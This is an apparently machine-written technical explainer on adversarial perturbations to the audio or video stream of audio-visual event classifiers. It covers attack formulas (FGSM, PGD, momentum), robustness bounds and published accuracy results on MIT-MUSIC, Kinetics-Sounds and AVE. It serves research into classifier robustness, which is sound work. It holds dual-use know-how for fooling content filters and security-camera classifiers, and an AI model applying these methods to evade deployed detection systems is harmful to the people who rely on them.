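# Adversarial attacks on the audio or video stream of audio-visual event classifiers

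## What is an audio-visual event classifier, and how is one of its streams attacked?

An audio-visual event classifier is a neural network that assigns an event or action label, such as "dog barking" or "playing cello", to a short clip by combining two input streams, the clip's sound and its video frames. In an adversarial attack, an attacker computes a small perturbation to one or both streams that makes the classifier answer wrongly but that a person would notice little or not at all. If the attacker alters only the sound, the frames still contain evidence for the right label, which might protect the classifier's decision. Researchers have tested this several times since 2020, and their results disagree about which stream is easier to exploit.

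Researchers usually give two practical reasons for studying these attacks. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition Through the Lens of Adversary*, point to the filters that Facebook and YouTube run on uploads, and to home-security cameras that should react to breaking glass, barking or screams. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, name the same two uses, though they only presume that Nest and Ring cameras run audio-visual models. An attacker who uploads a file can edit every audio sample and pixel in it, whereas one near a camera can play sounds at it but can do little to its video stream.

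### From clip to class scores

In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021), the classifier takes two inputs from a video clip, for example one of someone playing the cello. The first is six seconds of sound at 11,025 samples per second, and the second is the single video frame at the middle of that stretch. An audio encoder with eight convolutional layers turns the waveform, a list of 66,150 numbers, into a feature vector of 512 numbers. ResNet18, a standard image network, turns the frame into another 512. The classifier then combines the two vectors, a step called fusion, by placing them end to end. A final linear layer converts the 1,024 numbers into one score per class, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

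Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, write out what such a final layer does. With $\phi_a$ and $\phi_v$ for the two encoders, $x_a$ and $x_v$ for the audio and video inputs, and $W_a$, $W_v$ and $b$ for the layer's learned weights, the scores are

$$h(x) = W_a\,\phi_a(x_a) + W_v\,\phi_v(x_v) + b$$

So each class's score is the sum of an audio contribution, a video contribution and a constant. Other designs fuse the streams earlier or later, or add the vectors instead of joining them.

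Many classifiers take a spectrogram instead of a waveform. Li, Ma and colleagues feed their audio encoder a table of 400 time steps by 64 frequency bands on the Mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Their video encoder processes windows of several frames, first across space and then across time. Because the audio input is a table, their attack perturbs the table and does not directly produce a sound that a loudspeaker could play.

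### Datasets and measures

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of collections of short clips, largely from YouTube.

| Dataset | Size | Classes | What a label names | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | about 2 million clips | 527 | a sound event | Li, Ma and colleagues |
| VGGSound | about 182,600 clips | 309 | a sound event with a visible source | Yang and colleagues |
| MIT-MUSIC | 520 solo videos | 11 | a musical instrument | Tian and Xu |
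| AVE | 4,143 videos | 28 | an event | Tian and Xu |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 15,516 to 23,611 clips | 27, 31 or 34 | a human action | see below |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 55 hours, about 39,600 segments | verb plus noun | a kitchen action, filmed in first person | first release (2018) |

The stream a network learns to depend on may vary with whether the labels describe sounds, such as "siren", or actions, such as "ripping paper". AudioSet's labels are also weak, meaning they indicate that a siren occurs somewhere in a ten-second clip but not when.

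The name Kinetics-Sounds covers several different selections from Kinetics, a larger collection of action videos. Tian and Xu use 15,516 clips in 27 classes and mention that some of the original videos were no longer online. Yang and colleagues use about 22,000 clips in 31 classes, which the dataset's makers had chosen as actions that might be both visible and audible. Li, Qu and colleagues count 34 classes, with 22,107 training clips and 1,504 validation clips. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses 27 classes and gives the total as "1,551,610 second video clips", evidently 15,516 and "10-second" run together. Two papers that report results on Kinetics-Sounds may therefore use different clips and classes. MIT-MUSIC has the separate problem of being small. Tian and Xu test on only 104 of its videos,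 so a single video changes the result by almost one percentage point.

For datasets with one label per clip, researchers report accuracy, the share of test clips for which the correct class scores highest. An AudioSet clip can contain several sounds at once, such as speech, traffic and a siren, so the usual measure there is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator ranks all test clips by their score for that class. At each clip that contains the sound, the evaluator calculates the fraction of clips up to and including that one that contain it. The average of those fractions is the class's average precision, and mAP is the mean over classes. For example, if a test set has two siren clips and the classifier ranks them first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, which average to 0.75. If the two clips drop to third and sixth, the fractions are 1/3 and 2/6, and the average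 falls to 0.33.

Even strong models score well below the maximum mAP of 1. The best model of Li, Ma and colleagues reached 0.441 on clean clips, and the earlier AudioSet results they cite rose from 0.31 to 0.431. Accuracy depends on how the classes rank within each clip, while average precision depends on how the clips rank within each class. A perturbation that lowered the siren score by the same amount on every clip would therefore not change the siren's average precision, but it could still reduce accuracy a lot.

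Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which Zhang and colleagues equate with the misclassification rate on perturbed clips. Read literally, this definition includes clips the classifier would have got wrong anyway, so a classifier with 72% clean accuracy would have a 28% success rate without any attack.

### The attacker's aim, knowledge and budget

An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, which the survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes as raising the loss, the number that training minimizes, for the true label. A targeted attack tries to cause a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that label. Most studies of event classifiers use untargeted attacks because, according to Li, Ma and colleagues, a target adds a constraint to the search and weakens the attack. *SoundBreak*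 (2026) applies the same untargeted, audio-only setting to newer models that combine audio, video and language.

The standard attacker also has full access to the model, its architecture and all its parameters, which researchers call the white-box setting. Write $F$ for the whole classifier, $y$ for the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues the attacker then solves

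$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_a+\delta_a,\ x_v+\delta_v),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_a\|_p\le\epsilon_a,\ \ \|\delta_v\|_p\le\epsilon_v$$

Here $\delta_a$ and $\delta_v$ are the perturbations of the audio and the video, and $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_v$ are their budgets. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the soundtrack. The attacker raises the loss in order to change the label, which happens only once another class scores higher than the true one.

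The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of a perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value by up to $\epsilon$. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits the combined change across all values. The same budget can therefore allow very different perturbations under the two norms. If an attacker shifts all 66,150 samples of Tian and Xu's waveform by 0.06, the L-infinity norm is 0.06 but the L2 norm is about 15. Li, Ma and colleagues use an L2 budget of 0.3 on a table of 25,600 entries, which would change each entry by less than 0.002 if spread evenly.

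The size of a budget also depends on the scale of the inputs. A budget of 0.1 allows a much larger relative change when inputs run from 0 to 1 than when they run from 0 to 255. Even on the same scale, an audio sample and a pixel are different quantities, so setting $\epsilon_a=\epsilon_v$ does not guarantee equal disturbances.

### FGSM, PGD and MIM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images. For an audio-only attack on a two-stream classifier, the formula in Tian and Xu's version is

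$$x_a^{\text{adv}} = x_a + \epsilon_a\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal{L}(F(x_a,x_v),y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the clean clip through the classifier, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, to find how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each audio sample. These values form the gradient $\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal{L}$. The attacker keeps only their signs and moves every sample by $\epsilon_a$ in the direction that raises the loss. The video frame is unchanged, but it still affects the gradient because the loss depends on both streams. A video-only attack alters the frame in the same way and leaves the audio unchanged.

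Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ to explain why one small step can change a classifier's output. If the attacker shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output moves by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so the attacker has to compute the perturbation. FGSM is exactly optimal for a linear classifier. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the step to work.

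Perturbed values have to stay within the legal range of the input, which is 0 to 255 for an 8-bit pixel. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes how attackers clip values back into this range. For an L2 budget, the one-step attack divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign (*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, 2018).

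Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. For the audio stream, with step size $\alpha$,

$$x_a^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_a^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal{L}(F(x_a^{t},x_v),y)\big)\Big)$$

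The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget after each step. Under L-infinity, it caps the change to each sample at $\epsilon_a$. Under L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from random points within the budget. On image classifiers, their runs from up to 100,000 starting points ended at very similar losses. They conjecture from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better perturbations than PGD.

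Tian and Xu run ten steps, and Li, Qu and colleagues run twenty. In both papers led by Li, the update has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would lower the loss and help the classifier. The stated aim is to raise the loss, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake.

The momentum-based iterative method (MIM) changes how the attacker picks each step's direction. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, worried that an attack which greedily follows the latest gradient gets stuck at poor local maxima of the loss. They keep a running total $g$ of past gradients instead. In the form that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, adapted to the audio stream,

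$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal{L}(F(x_a^{t},x_v),y)}{\|\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal{L}(F(x_a^{t},x_v),y)\|_1},\qquad x_a^{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x_a^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

The L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and dividing by it puts the gradients from all steps on a common scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight older gradients keep. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha=\epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so the steps together cannot exceed the budget. With $\mu=0$ the method is plain iterated FGSM.

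### One clip or many, one stream or both

So far the attacker has computed a new perturbation for each clip. Even to attack only the audio, the attacker needs each clip's frames as well as its sound, because the gradient depends on both. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker computes over many clips and then adds to new ones. Li, Ma and colleagues compute theirs on the whole AudioSet training set and test it on the whole evaluation set. They look for the one perturbation that maximises the average loss, $\max_\delta \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]$. A per-clip attacker gets the average of the separate maxima, $\mathbb{E}[\max_\delta \mathcal{L}]$. The first can never exceed the second under the same budget, so a universal attack is harder. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) refer to universal perturbations but print the per-clip formula, so it is unclear which kind they used.

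The budgets also define the three conditions that studies compare. The attack is audio-only when $\epsilon_v=0$, video-only when $\epsilon_a=0$, and joint when both are above zero. In a joint attack, the attacker takes the gradient with respect to both inputs and updates $\delta_a$ and $\delta_v$ together. A joint attacker with the same budgets could leave either stream unchanged, so the highest loss it can reach is at least as high as in either single-stream attack. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether the audio-only or the video-only attack does more damage.

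## How can a change to one stream overturn a decision that the other stream supports?

Many audio-visual event classifiers add up the evidence from their two streams, so a large enough error in one stream can outweigh correct evidence from the other. In a classifier that concatenates its audio and video features, the final linear layer does this addition. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei et al., 2022) splits that layer's weights into an audio block $W_a$ and a video block $W_v$ to estimate how strongly each stream on its own supports the correct class. A classifier that adds the two feature vectors before the linear layer also sums the streams' contributions, but both streams share one set of weights.

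### How one part of the score outweighs the other

The label depends on the differences between class scores. For the true class $y$ and a rival class $j$, the lead of the true class is

$$M_j(x)=h_y(x)-h_j(x)=A_j(x_a)+V_j(x_v)+\beta_j$$

The audio part is $A_j(x_a)=(W_{a,y}-W_{a,j})\,\phi_a(x_a)$, where $W_{a,y}$ is the row of $W_a$ for class $y$. The video part $V_j$ has the same form, and $\beta_j=b_y-b_j$ is a constant. The classifier is right if the lead $M_j$ is positive for every rival class $j$, and the margin is the smallest of these leads.

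Suppose that for a clip of a barking dog, whose nearest rival class is "siren", the audio part of the margin is 1, the video part is 3 and the constant is 0. The margin is then 4, and because softmax exponentiates the scores, the classifier rates "dog barking" $e^4\approx 55$ times as probable as "siren". An attacker who perturbs only the sound cannot change the video part. But if the perturbation moves the audio part from 1 to −3.5, the margin falls to −0.5 and the classifier answers wrongly, even though the frames support "dog barking" as strongly as before.

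Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model of this kind "multimodally additive". They study images paired with text, and point out that in such a model each image contributes a fixed score whatever text accompanies it. In the dog clip, the attacker therefore cannot reduce the video part by editing the sound, but the classifier also cannot discount the sound when it clashes with the frames. Because the classifier adds raw scores, there is no limit on the audio part either. If it averaged the two streams' probabilities instead, an attack on one stream could shift the probability of a class by at most one half.

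The sum alone does not prove that an attack will work. The attacker has to find a sound within the budget whose features push the audio part below −3, and the audio encoder may not produce such features for any sound that close to the original.

### An existence proof with disagreeing streams

Li, Qu and colleagues use the additive form to argue against what they call a vague notion that models with several inputs are generally more robust than models with one. They state in Theorem 1 that, for at least one clip in the dataset, the fused model's label changes under a perturbation of one stream that is no larger than the threshold for flipping that stream's own prediction.

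The proof uses two classes, −1 and +1, and the fused model chooses between them by the sign of the total score. The correct label is −1. On the chosen clip, the audio part is $-s$, which favours the correct label, and the video part is $+t$, which favours the wrong one. If $s<t$, the fused model is wrong without any attack. If $s\ge t$, let $\epsilon_A$ be the smallest audio budget at which an attacker can raise the audio part to zero. The audio part changes continuously as the perturbation grows, so it passes $-t/2$ at a budget below $\epsilon_A$. The total is then $-t/2+t=t/2$, which is positive, so the label has flipped. With $s=3$ and $t=2$, for example, the attacker only has to raise the audio part from −3 to just above −2, whereas flipping a prediction based on audio alone would require raising it to 0.

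So the proof relies on a clean video stream that already favours the wrong label. If the frames support the correct label instead, the video part is $-t$, and the audio part would have to rise above $+t$ to flip the decision. A perturbation of size $\epsilon_A$ brings it only to zero. On such a clip, the clean video makes the fused model harder to flip than its audio part alone.

The theorem refutes the claim that fused models are more robust on every clip, but it doesn't show how often single-stream attacks succeed or how large they have to be. It would still hold for a fused classifier that resisted these attacks on all but one of 10,000 clips. The case $s<t$ involves no attack, since the model was already wrong. The comparison is also narrow, because the "audio prediction" in the proof comes from the fused model's own audio weights. A classifier trained on sound alone would have different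 weights and a different threshold.

Li, Qu and colleagues liken the phenomenon to the McGurk effect, in which people who hear one syllable while watching lips form another often perceive a third. They suggest that fusion similarly distorts the decision boundary. Their proof requires only addition, not this distortion. Their evidence that single-stream attacks are a practical problem comes from their experiments.

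### From margin to minimum budget

Yang and colleagues derive how large a perturbation has to be before it can change the label. They write the audio part of the lead as a product of two terms:

$$A_j(x_a)=c_a\,\zeta_a(x_a),\qquad c_a=\|W_{a,y}-W_{a,j}\|_2,\qquad \zeta_a(x_a)=\frac{(W_{a,y}-W_{a,j})\,\phi_a(x_a)}{\|W_{a,y}-W_{a,j}\|_2}$$

The term $\zeta_a$ is the audio stream's own margin. It is the distance between the clip's audio features and the plane on which the audio part favours neither class, with a plus sign on the correct side. The integration factor $c_a$ converts this distance into score. The video stream has its own $\zeta_v$ and $c_v$. All four depend on the rival class, but dropping the subscript $j$ makes the formulas easier to read:

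$$M(x)=c_a\,\zeta_a(x_a)+c_v\,\zeta_v(x_v)+\beta$$

In the dog clip, the audio part of 1 could be a margin of 0.25 multiplied by a factor of 4, and the video part of 3 could be a margin of 3 multiplied by a factor of 1.

The attacker changes the sound and can only affect the features through the encoder. Yang and colleagues therefore need a limit on how fast the audio margin can change with the input, and they use a Lipschitz constant $\tau_a$:

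$$|\zeta_a(x_a)-\zeta_a(x_a')|\le\tau_a\,\|x_a-x_a'\|_2$$

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes such a constant, loosely, as a bound on a function's slope. If $\tau_a=2$, a perturbation of L2 size 0.1 can change the audio margin by at most 0.2. That change then affects the score through $c_a$, so the fastest possible change in score per unit of audio perturbation is the product

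$$\eta_a=c_a\,\tau_a$$

Yang and colleagues call this product the vulnerability indicator. Neither factor means much alone, because each depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all the audio features by ten and dividing the audio weights by ten would leave the classifier's output unchanged for every clip, but $c_a$ would fall to a tenth of its value and $\tau_a$ would rise tenfold. Their product, $\eta_a$, would stay the same. Yang and colleagues expect $c$ to be larger for the stream a classifier prefers, but that interpretation makes sense only if the two encoders produce features on comparable scales.

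The bound for an audio-only attack now takes two lines. Let $x_a'$ be a perturbed sound that brings the true class and its rival level, so that the lead is zero. The video part and the constant are the same before and after the attack, so they cancel when one subtracts the perturbed lead from the clean one:

$$M(x)=M(x)-0=c_a\big(\zeta_a(x_a)-\zeta_a(x_a')\big)\le c_a\,\tau_a\,\|\delta_a\|_2=\eta_a\,\|\delta_a\|_2$$

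Dividing by $\eta_a$ gives Proposition 3.4 of Yang and colleagues, here with its counterpart for a video-only attack:

$$\|\delta_a\|_2\ge\frac{M(x)}{\eta_a},\qquad\qquad \|\delta_v\|_2\ge\frac{M(x)}{\eta_v}$$

The numerators are equal because both attackers start from the same clean clip and have to remove the same total lead. The clean stream drops out of the subtraction, but $M(x)$ still includes its contribution. The denominators differ because each attacker can reduce the lead only through one encoder and one block of weights. The bound does not depend on which stream supplied the lead. In the dog clip, the audio attacker has to push the audio part from 1 to −3, a change of 4. If the audio had supplied 3 and the video 1, the attacker would have had to push it from 3 to −1, which is also a change of 4. A stream that contributes little to the correct answer can therefore still overturn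 it, provided its part of the score can change fast enough.

For a joint attack, both differences remain after the subtraction. Yang and colleagues limit each one by its Lipschitz constant and then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives their Theorem 3.3:

$$M(x)\le\eta_a\|\delta_a\|_2+\eta_v\|\delta_v\|_2\le\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}\;\|\delta\|_2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\|\delta\|_2\ge\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}}$$

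Here $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\|\delta_a\|_2^2+\|\delta_v\|_2^2}$ is the combined size of the two perturbations. The published proof also includes a longer argument that the smallest successful attack never increases either stream's margin. The bound holds without that argument, because a number is never larger than its absolute value.

Dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant was already a known technique. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) used it for single-input classifiers, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives a general version for any number of classes and a choice of norms. Yang and colleagues added a separate denominator for each stream. *SAGG* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) obtains a similar single-stream bound, $M/(2L)$, for the same type of classifier, where $L$ is the encoder's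 Lipschitz constant multiplied by the norm of that stream's weight block. The 2 appears because Zhang and Zhang allow the true class's score to fall and the rival's to rise at the maximum rate simultaneously. Yang and colleagues limit the difference between the two scores directly, which gives a larger guaranteed budget.

### A worked example

Suppose both encoders in the dog example have $\tau=2$. With $c_a=4$ and $c_v=1$, the indicators are $\eta_a=8$ and $\eta_v=2$, and the margin is still 4. The table also includes the case where the video is as vulnerable as the audio.

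| Attack | Minimum L2 budget | With $\eta_a=8$, $\eta_v=2$ | With $\eta_a=\eta_v=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-only | $4/\eta_a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Video-only | $4/\eta_v$ | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Joint | $4/\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}$ | 0.485 | 0.354 |

When the audio is four times as vulnerable as the video, perturbing both streams instead of the audio alone lowers the minimum perturbation from 0.5 to about 0.485, a reduction of 3%. The best split puts about 0.47 into the audio and 0.12 into the video, and the video perturbation removes only 0.24 of the 4-point lead. If the two streams are equally vulnerable, the reduction is 29%, the most that adding a second stream can achieve under this measure.

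These figures assume that the attacker has one budget to divide between the streams. Many experiments give each stream its own budget, so perturbing the video leaves the audio budget unchanged. With a budget of $\epsilon$ in each stream, the condition becomes $8\epsilon+2\epsilon\ge4$, and the minimum is 0.4 per stream. This is a fifth less than the audio budget needed to attack the audio alone. A small reported difference between audio-only and joint attacks may therefore mean that the streams are very uneven, but its size also depends on whether the streams share a budget.

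The table covers only one rival class, and the class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest one to reach. Suppose that a third class, "wolf howling", trails "dog barking" by 5 points, but that the audio attacker can close this gap at a rate of 20 points per unit of perturbation. The attacker then needs a budget of at least 0.25 to reach that class, half of what "siren" requires. Yang and colleagues state their theorem for the closest class, which their proof calls the runner-up. Hein and Andriushchenko calculate the ratio of gap to rate for every rival and take the smallest, which is necessary to guarantee that the label cannot change.

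### What a lower bound leaves open

In the example, 0.5 is the smallest budget that could be enough. No audio-only attack can succeed below it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses, and an attack above it may still fail. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* with a graph of the lead against the size of the perturbation. The curve starts at the clean lead and must stay inside a double cone whose sides slope at plus and minus the Lipschitz constant. The lead reaches zero at the minimum budget only if the curve runs straight down the lower edge of the cone. If the curve flattens out, the lead reaches zero at a larger perturbation or not at all.

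The curve does follow the edge when the classifier is fully linear, with linear encoders as well as a linear final layer. The audio part then equals $u_a\cdot x_a$ plus a constant, where $u_a$ is a fixed vector of length $\eta_a$. An attacker can reduce the lead to exactly zero by moving the sound a distance of $M/\eta_a$ directly against $u_a$, as long as the perturbed samples stay within their legal range. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that their bound is exact in this case. However, the encoders in audio-visual classifiers are deep networks, so a linear final layer alone does not make the bound exact.

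How far the bound falls short for a deep network depends partly on where one measures the slope. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that a good classifier should be nearly flat within each class and steep only at the boundaries between classes. A Lipschitz constant that covers all possible inputs is as large as the slope at the steepest boundary, even for a clip far from it. They instead use the steepest slope within a ball around the input, and in their experiments these local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. In the example, an eightfold reduction in $\eta_a$ would raise the guaranteed audio budget from 0.5 to 4.

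Because the bounds are loose, the stream with the smaller lower bound does not necessarily have the smaller true minimum. Yang and colleagues argue that a larger $\eta$ for a stream makes attacks on it more effective, and they use this to explain why audio-only attacks did more damage in their experiments. But the audio encoder might reach its steepest slope only on sounds that no small perturbation of the dog clip can produce. The true minimum could then be 3.0 for the audio and 2.1 for the video, which is consistent with both bounds and makes the video the weaker stream.

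A successful attack can show which stream is weaker on a given clip. Weng and colleagues note that the size of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on the true minimum. If an audio-only attack on the dog clip succeeds at 0.9, the true audio minimum lies between 0.5 and 0.9. No video-only attack below 2.0 can succeed, so the audio is the weaker stream on that clip. This reasoning requires valid Lipschitz constants, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the constant for a stream's margin takes a lot of computation to find.

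On Kinetics-Sounds, Yang and colleagues map $\eta$ for pairs of classes in a conventionally trained model and find the audio stream more vulnerable than the video. Zhang and Zhang use the same dataset to estimate the Lipschitz constants of the two encoders in a plain concatenation model, and get 8.74 for audio and 6.31 for video. They calculate these values from the encoders' Jacobians, the matrices of local slopes, only at the points they checked, so the true constants could be larger. The constants also leave out the final layer's weights, so the ratio of about 1.4 between them is not a ratio of vulnerability indicators. Both sets of estimates are in score or feature units per unit of input, so rescaling the waveform or the pixels would change them.

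### Classifiers whose scores do not add

The derivation requires a lead that splits into an audio part and a video part. Late fusion, in which each stream has its own complete classifier, meets this condition if the final score is a fixed weighted sum of the two classifiers' scores. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to this design, with the fusion weights $w_a$ and $w_v$ in place of $c_a$ and $c_v$. Some late-fusion systems recalculate the weights for each clip, so an attacker could change the weights as well as the scores, but the paper's proof uses the same weights before and after the perturbation.

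If the joined features pass through several layers with nonlinear steps between them, the classifier can no longer be separated into an audio block and a video block. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) handles such classifiers by replacing one stream's features with zeros and observing what the model predicts from the other. This estimates what each stream contributes on a clean clip, but does not bound how quickly an attacker could change that contribution.

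A model that can combine its inputs nonadditively does not necessarily do so. Hessel and Lee tested this by running trained image-text models on every pairing of the test images and texts, including mismatched ones, and averaging the outputs to find the closest additive model. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images that was balanced so that models would need both inputs, the additive version of a transformer had an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 70.3% for the original. On seven tasks without such balancing, the additive versions often did about as well as the originals. Event recognition may resemble these seven tasks, since the sight or the sound of a barking dog is often enough for the label. But a model that is close to additive on ordinary clips might not be on perturbed ones, because the attacker can search for inputs on which the additive approximation fails.

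Transformers that exchange information between the streams break the assumption more directly. Such a model represents sound and frames as lists of feature vectors called tokens, and each layer can update the video tokens using the audio tokens. A perturbation of the sound then changes the video part of the score too, so the untouched frames no longer contribute a fixed amount. Yang and colleagues tried their training method on a transformer of this type but described it as "beyond our assumption". In an appendix they extend the bound to fusion at intermediate layers by adding a cross-stream constant $\tau_{va}$, which limits how fast the video margin can change with the sound. For an audio-only attack, the same steps give

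$$\|\delta_a\|_2\ge\frac{M(x)}{c_a\,\tau_{aa}+c_v\,\tau_{va}}$$

where $\tau_{aa}$ is the audio margin's own constant. The numerator is still the whole clean lead, but the denominator now includes the video stream's integration factor. A classifier with a very stable audio margin could therefore still be vulnerable to an audio-only attack, if the sound has a strong enough effect on the video tokens. The appendix states the formula without measuring the cross-stream constants.

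## Does a clean second stream protect the decision?

Tian and Xu measured how often single-stream attacks succeed in practice, which a lower bound on the budget cannot show. Across three datasets, the clean stream prevented few errors under their strongest attacks. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Karren Yang, Wan-Yi Lin and colleagues, a different group from the Yang and colleagues who derived the vulnerability indicator, found that a classifier with two clean inputs and one attacked input failed almost every time. Zhang and colleagues list both papers among the few early studies of the problem.

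### Three attacks on a two-stream classifier

Tian and Xu attack the concatenation classifier described at the start, which takes six seconds of sound and one frame. The ResNet18 that processes the frame is pretrained, but they mention no pretraining for the audio network. Both encoders end in global max pooling, which keeps only each feature's largest value across the input. The audio network's convolutions and pooling steps reduce the 66,150 samples to about 16 time positions. An attacker can therefore switch a feature on for the whole clip by raising it at just one position. To switch a feature off, the attacker has to lower it at every position where it is high.

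Tian and Xu also train a sound-only model and a frame-only model. On MIT-MUSIC, with 312 training videos and 104 test videos, the sound-only model reaches 59.62% accuracy, the frame-only model 81.73% and the fused classifier 88.46%. On Kinetics-Sounds, with 9,309 training clips and 3,103 test clips, the three models reach 35.99%, 66.08% and 72.42%. So fusion improves accuracy on clean clips, and the frame is more informative than the sound on both datasets.

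The next table gives the fused classifier's accuracy under attack, in percent. The L-infinity budget is 0.12 for the single-stream attacks and 0.06 in each stream for the joint attack.

| Dataset | Attack | Clean | Audio-only | Video-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | FGSM | 88.46 | 50.00 | 25.00 | 15.38 |
| MIT-MUSIC | PGD | 88.46 | 13.46 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| MIT-MUSIC | MIM | 88.46 | 6.73 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
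| Kinetics-Sounds | FGSM | 72.42 | 33.38 | 15.08 | 8.18 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | PGD | 72.42 | 6.22 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | MIM | 72.42 | 3.87 | 1.55 | 0.32 |

Under MIM, the classifier still labels 7 of the 104 MIT-MUSIC videos correctly when only the audio is attacked, and 2 when only the video is attacked. Random guessing among 11 instruments would get about 9 right. The attacks can push accuracy below chance because they steer the classifier away from the true label.

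The joint attack does the most damage in every row, although it has only half the budget in each stream. If the classifier were fully linear, the joint attack's effect on each clip would be the average of the two single-stream attacks' effects, so it could not exceed the stronger of them. It could still do more damage than either attack across a whole dataset if the sound were the weaker stream on some clips and the frame on others. The encoders are also not linear, so the first half of a budget may do more harm than the second.

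### Worse than ignoring the attacked stream

Someone who knew that an attacker had perturbed the sound could use the frame-only model, which would get 85 of the 104 MIT-MUSIC videos right. The fused classifier would get only 7 right, even though it has the same clean frame. If the attacker had perturbed the frame instead, the sound-only model would get 62 right and the fused classifier 2. Tian and Xu describe these gaps as drops of 91.76% and 96.77%, relative to the single-stream models' accuracy. In percentage points, they are 75.0 and 57.7.

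The same holds on Kinetics-Sounds, where the fused classifier scores 3.87% under the audio-only MIM attack and the frame-only model would score 66.08%. Even single-step FGSM brings the fused classifier below the frame-only model. The perturbed sound contributes to every class score in the fused classifier but never reaches the frame-only model.

This comparison sets a high standard, because choosing the right single-stream model requires knowing which stream the attacker changed. Always using the frame-only model would give immunity to audio-only attacks, but it would lower clean accuracy on MIT-MUSIC by 6.7 points and leave the classifier exposed to attacks on the frame.

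### Better than the attacked stream alone

A clean stream could still help even if the classifier falls short of that standard. Comparing the fused classifier with a single-stream model whose only input is under attack can test this. Tian and Xu report these results with a budget of 0.06 for every attack, mostly in their supplement, which also adds the AVE dataset. AVE has 402 test videos, and clean accuracy on it is 29.85% for sound only, 65.17% for the frame only and 70.40% for the fused classifier.

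| Dataset | Attack | Fused, audio-only attack | Sound-only model, attacked | Fused, video-only attack | Frame-only model, attacked | Fused, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | FGSM | 51.92 | 0.00 | 45.19 | 11.54 | 15.38 |
| MIT-MUSIC | MIM | 20.19 | 0.00 | 16.35 | 11.54 | 0.00 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | FGSM | 36.40 | 1.87 | 26.35 | 18.72 | 8.09 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | MIM | 11.18 | 0.10 | 9.63 | 5.77 | 0.32 |
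| AVE | FGSM | 40.55 | 1.24 | 24.88 | 17.66 | 8.71 |
| AVE | MIM | 15.17 | 0.00 | 10.20 | 5.22 | 0.25 |

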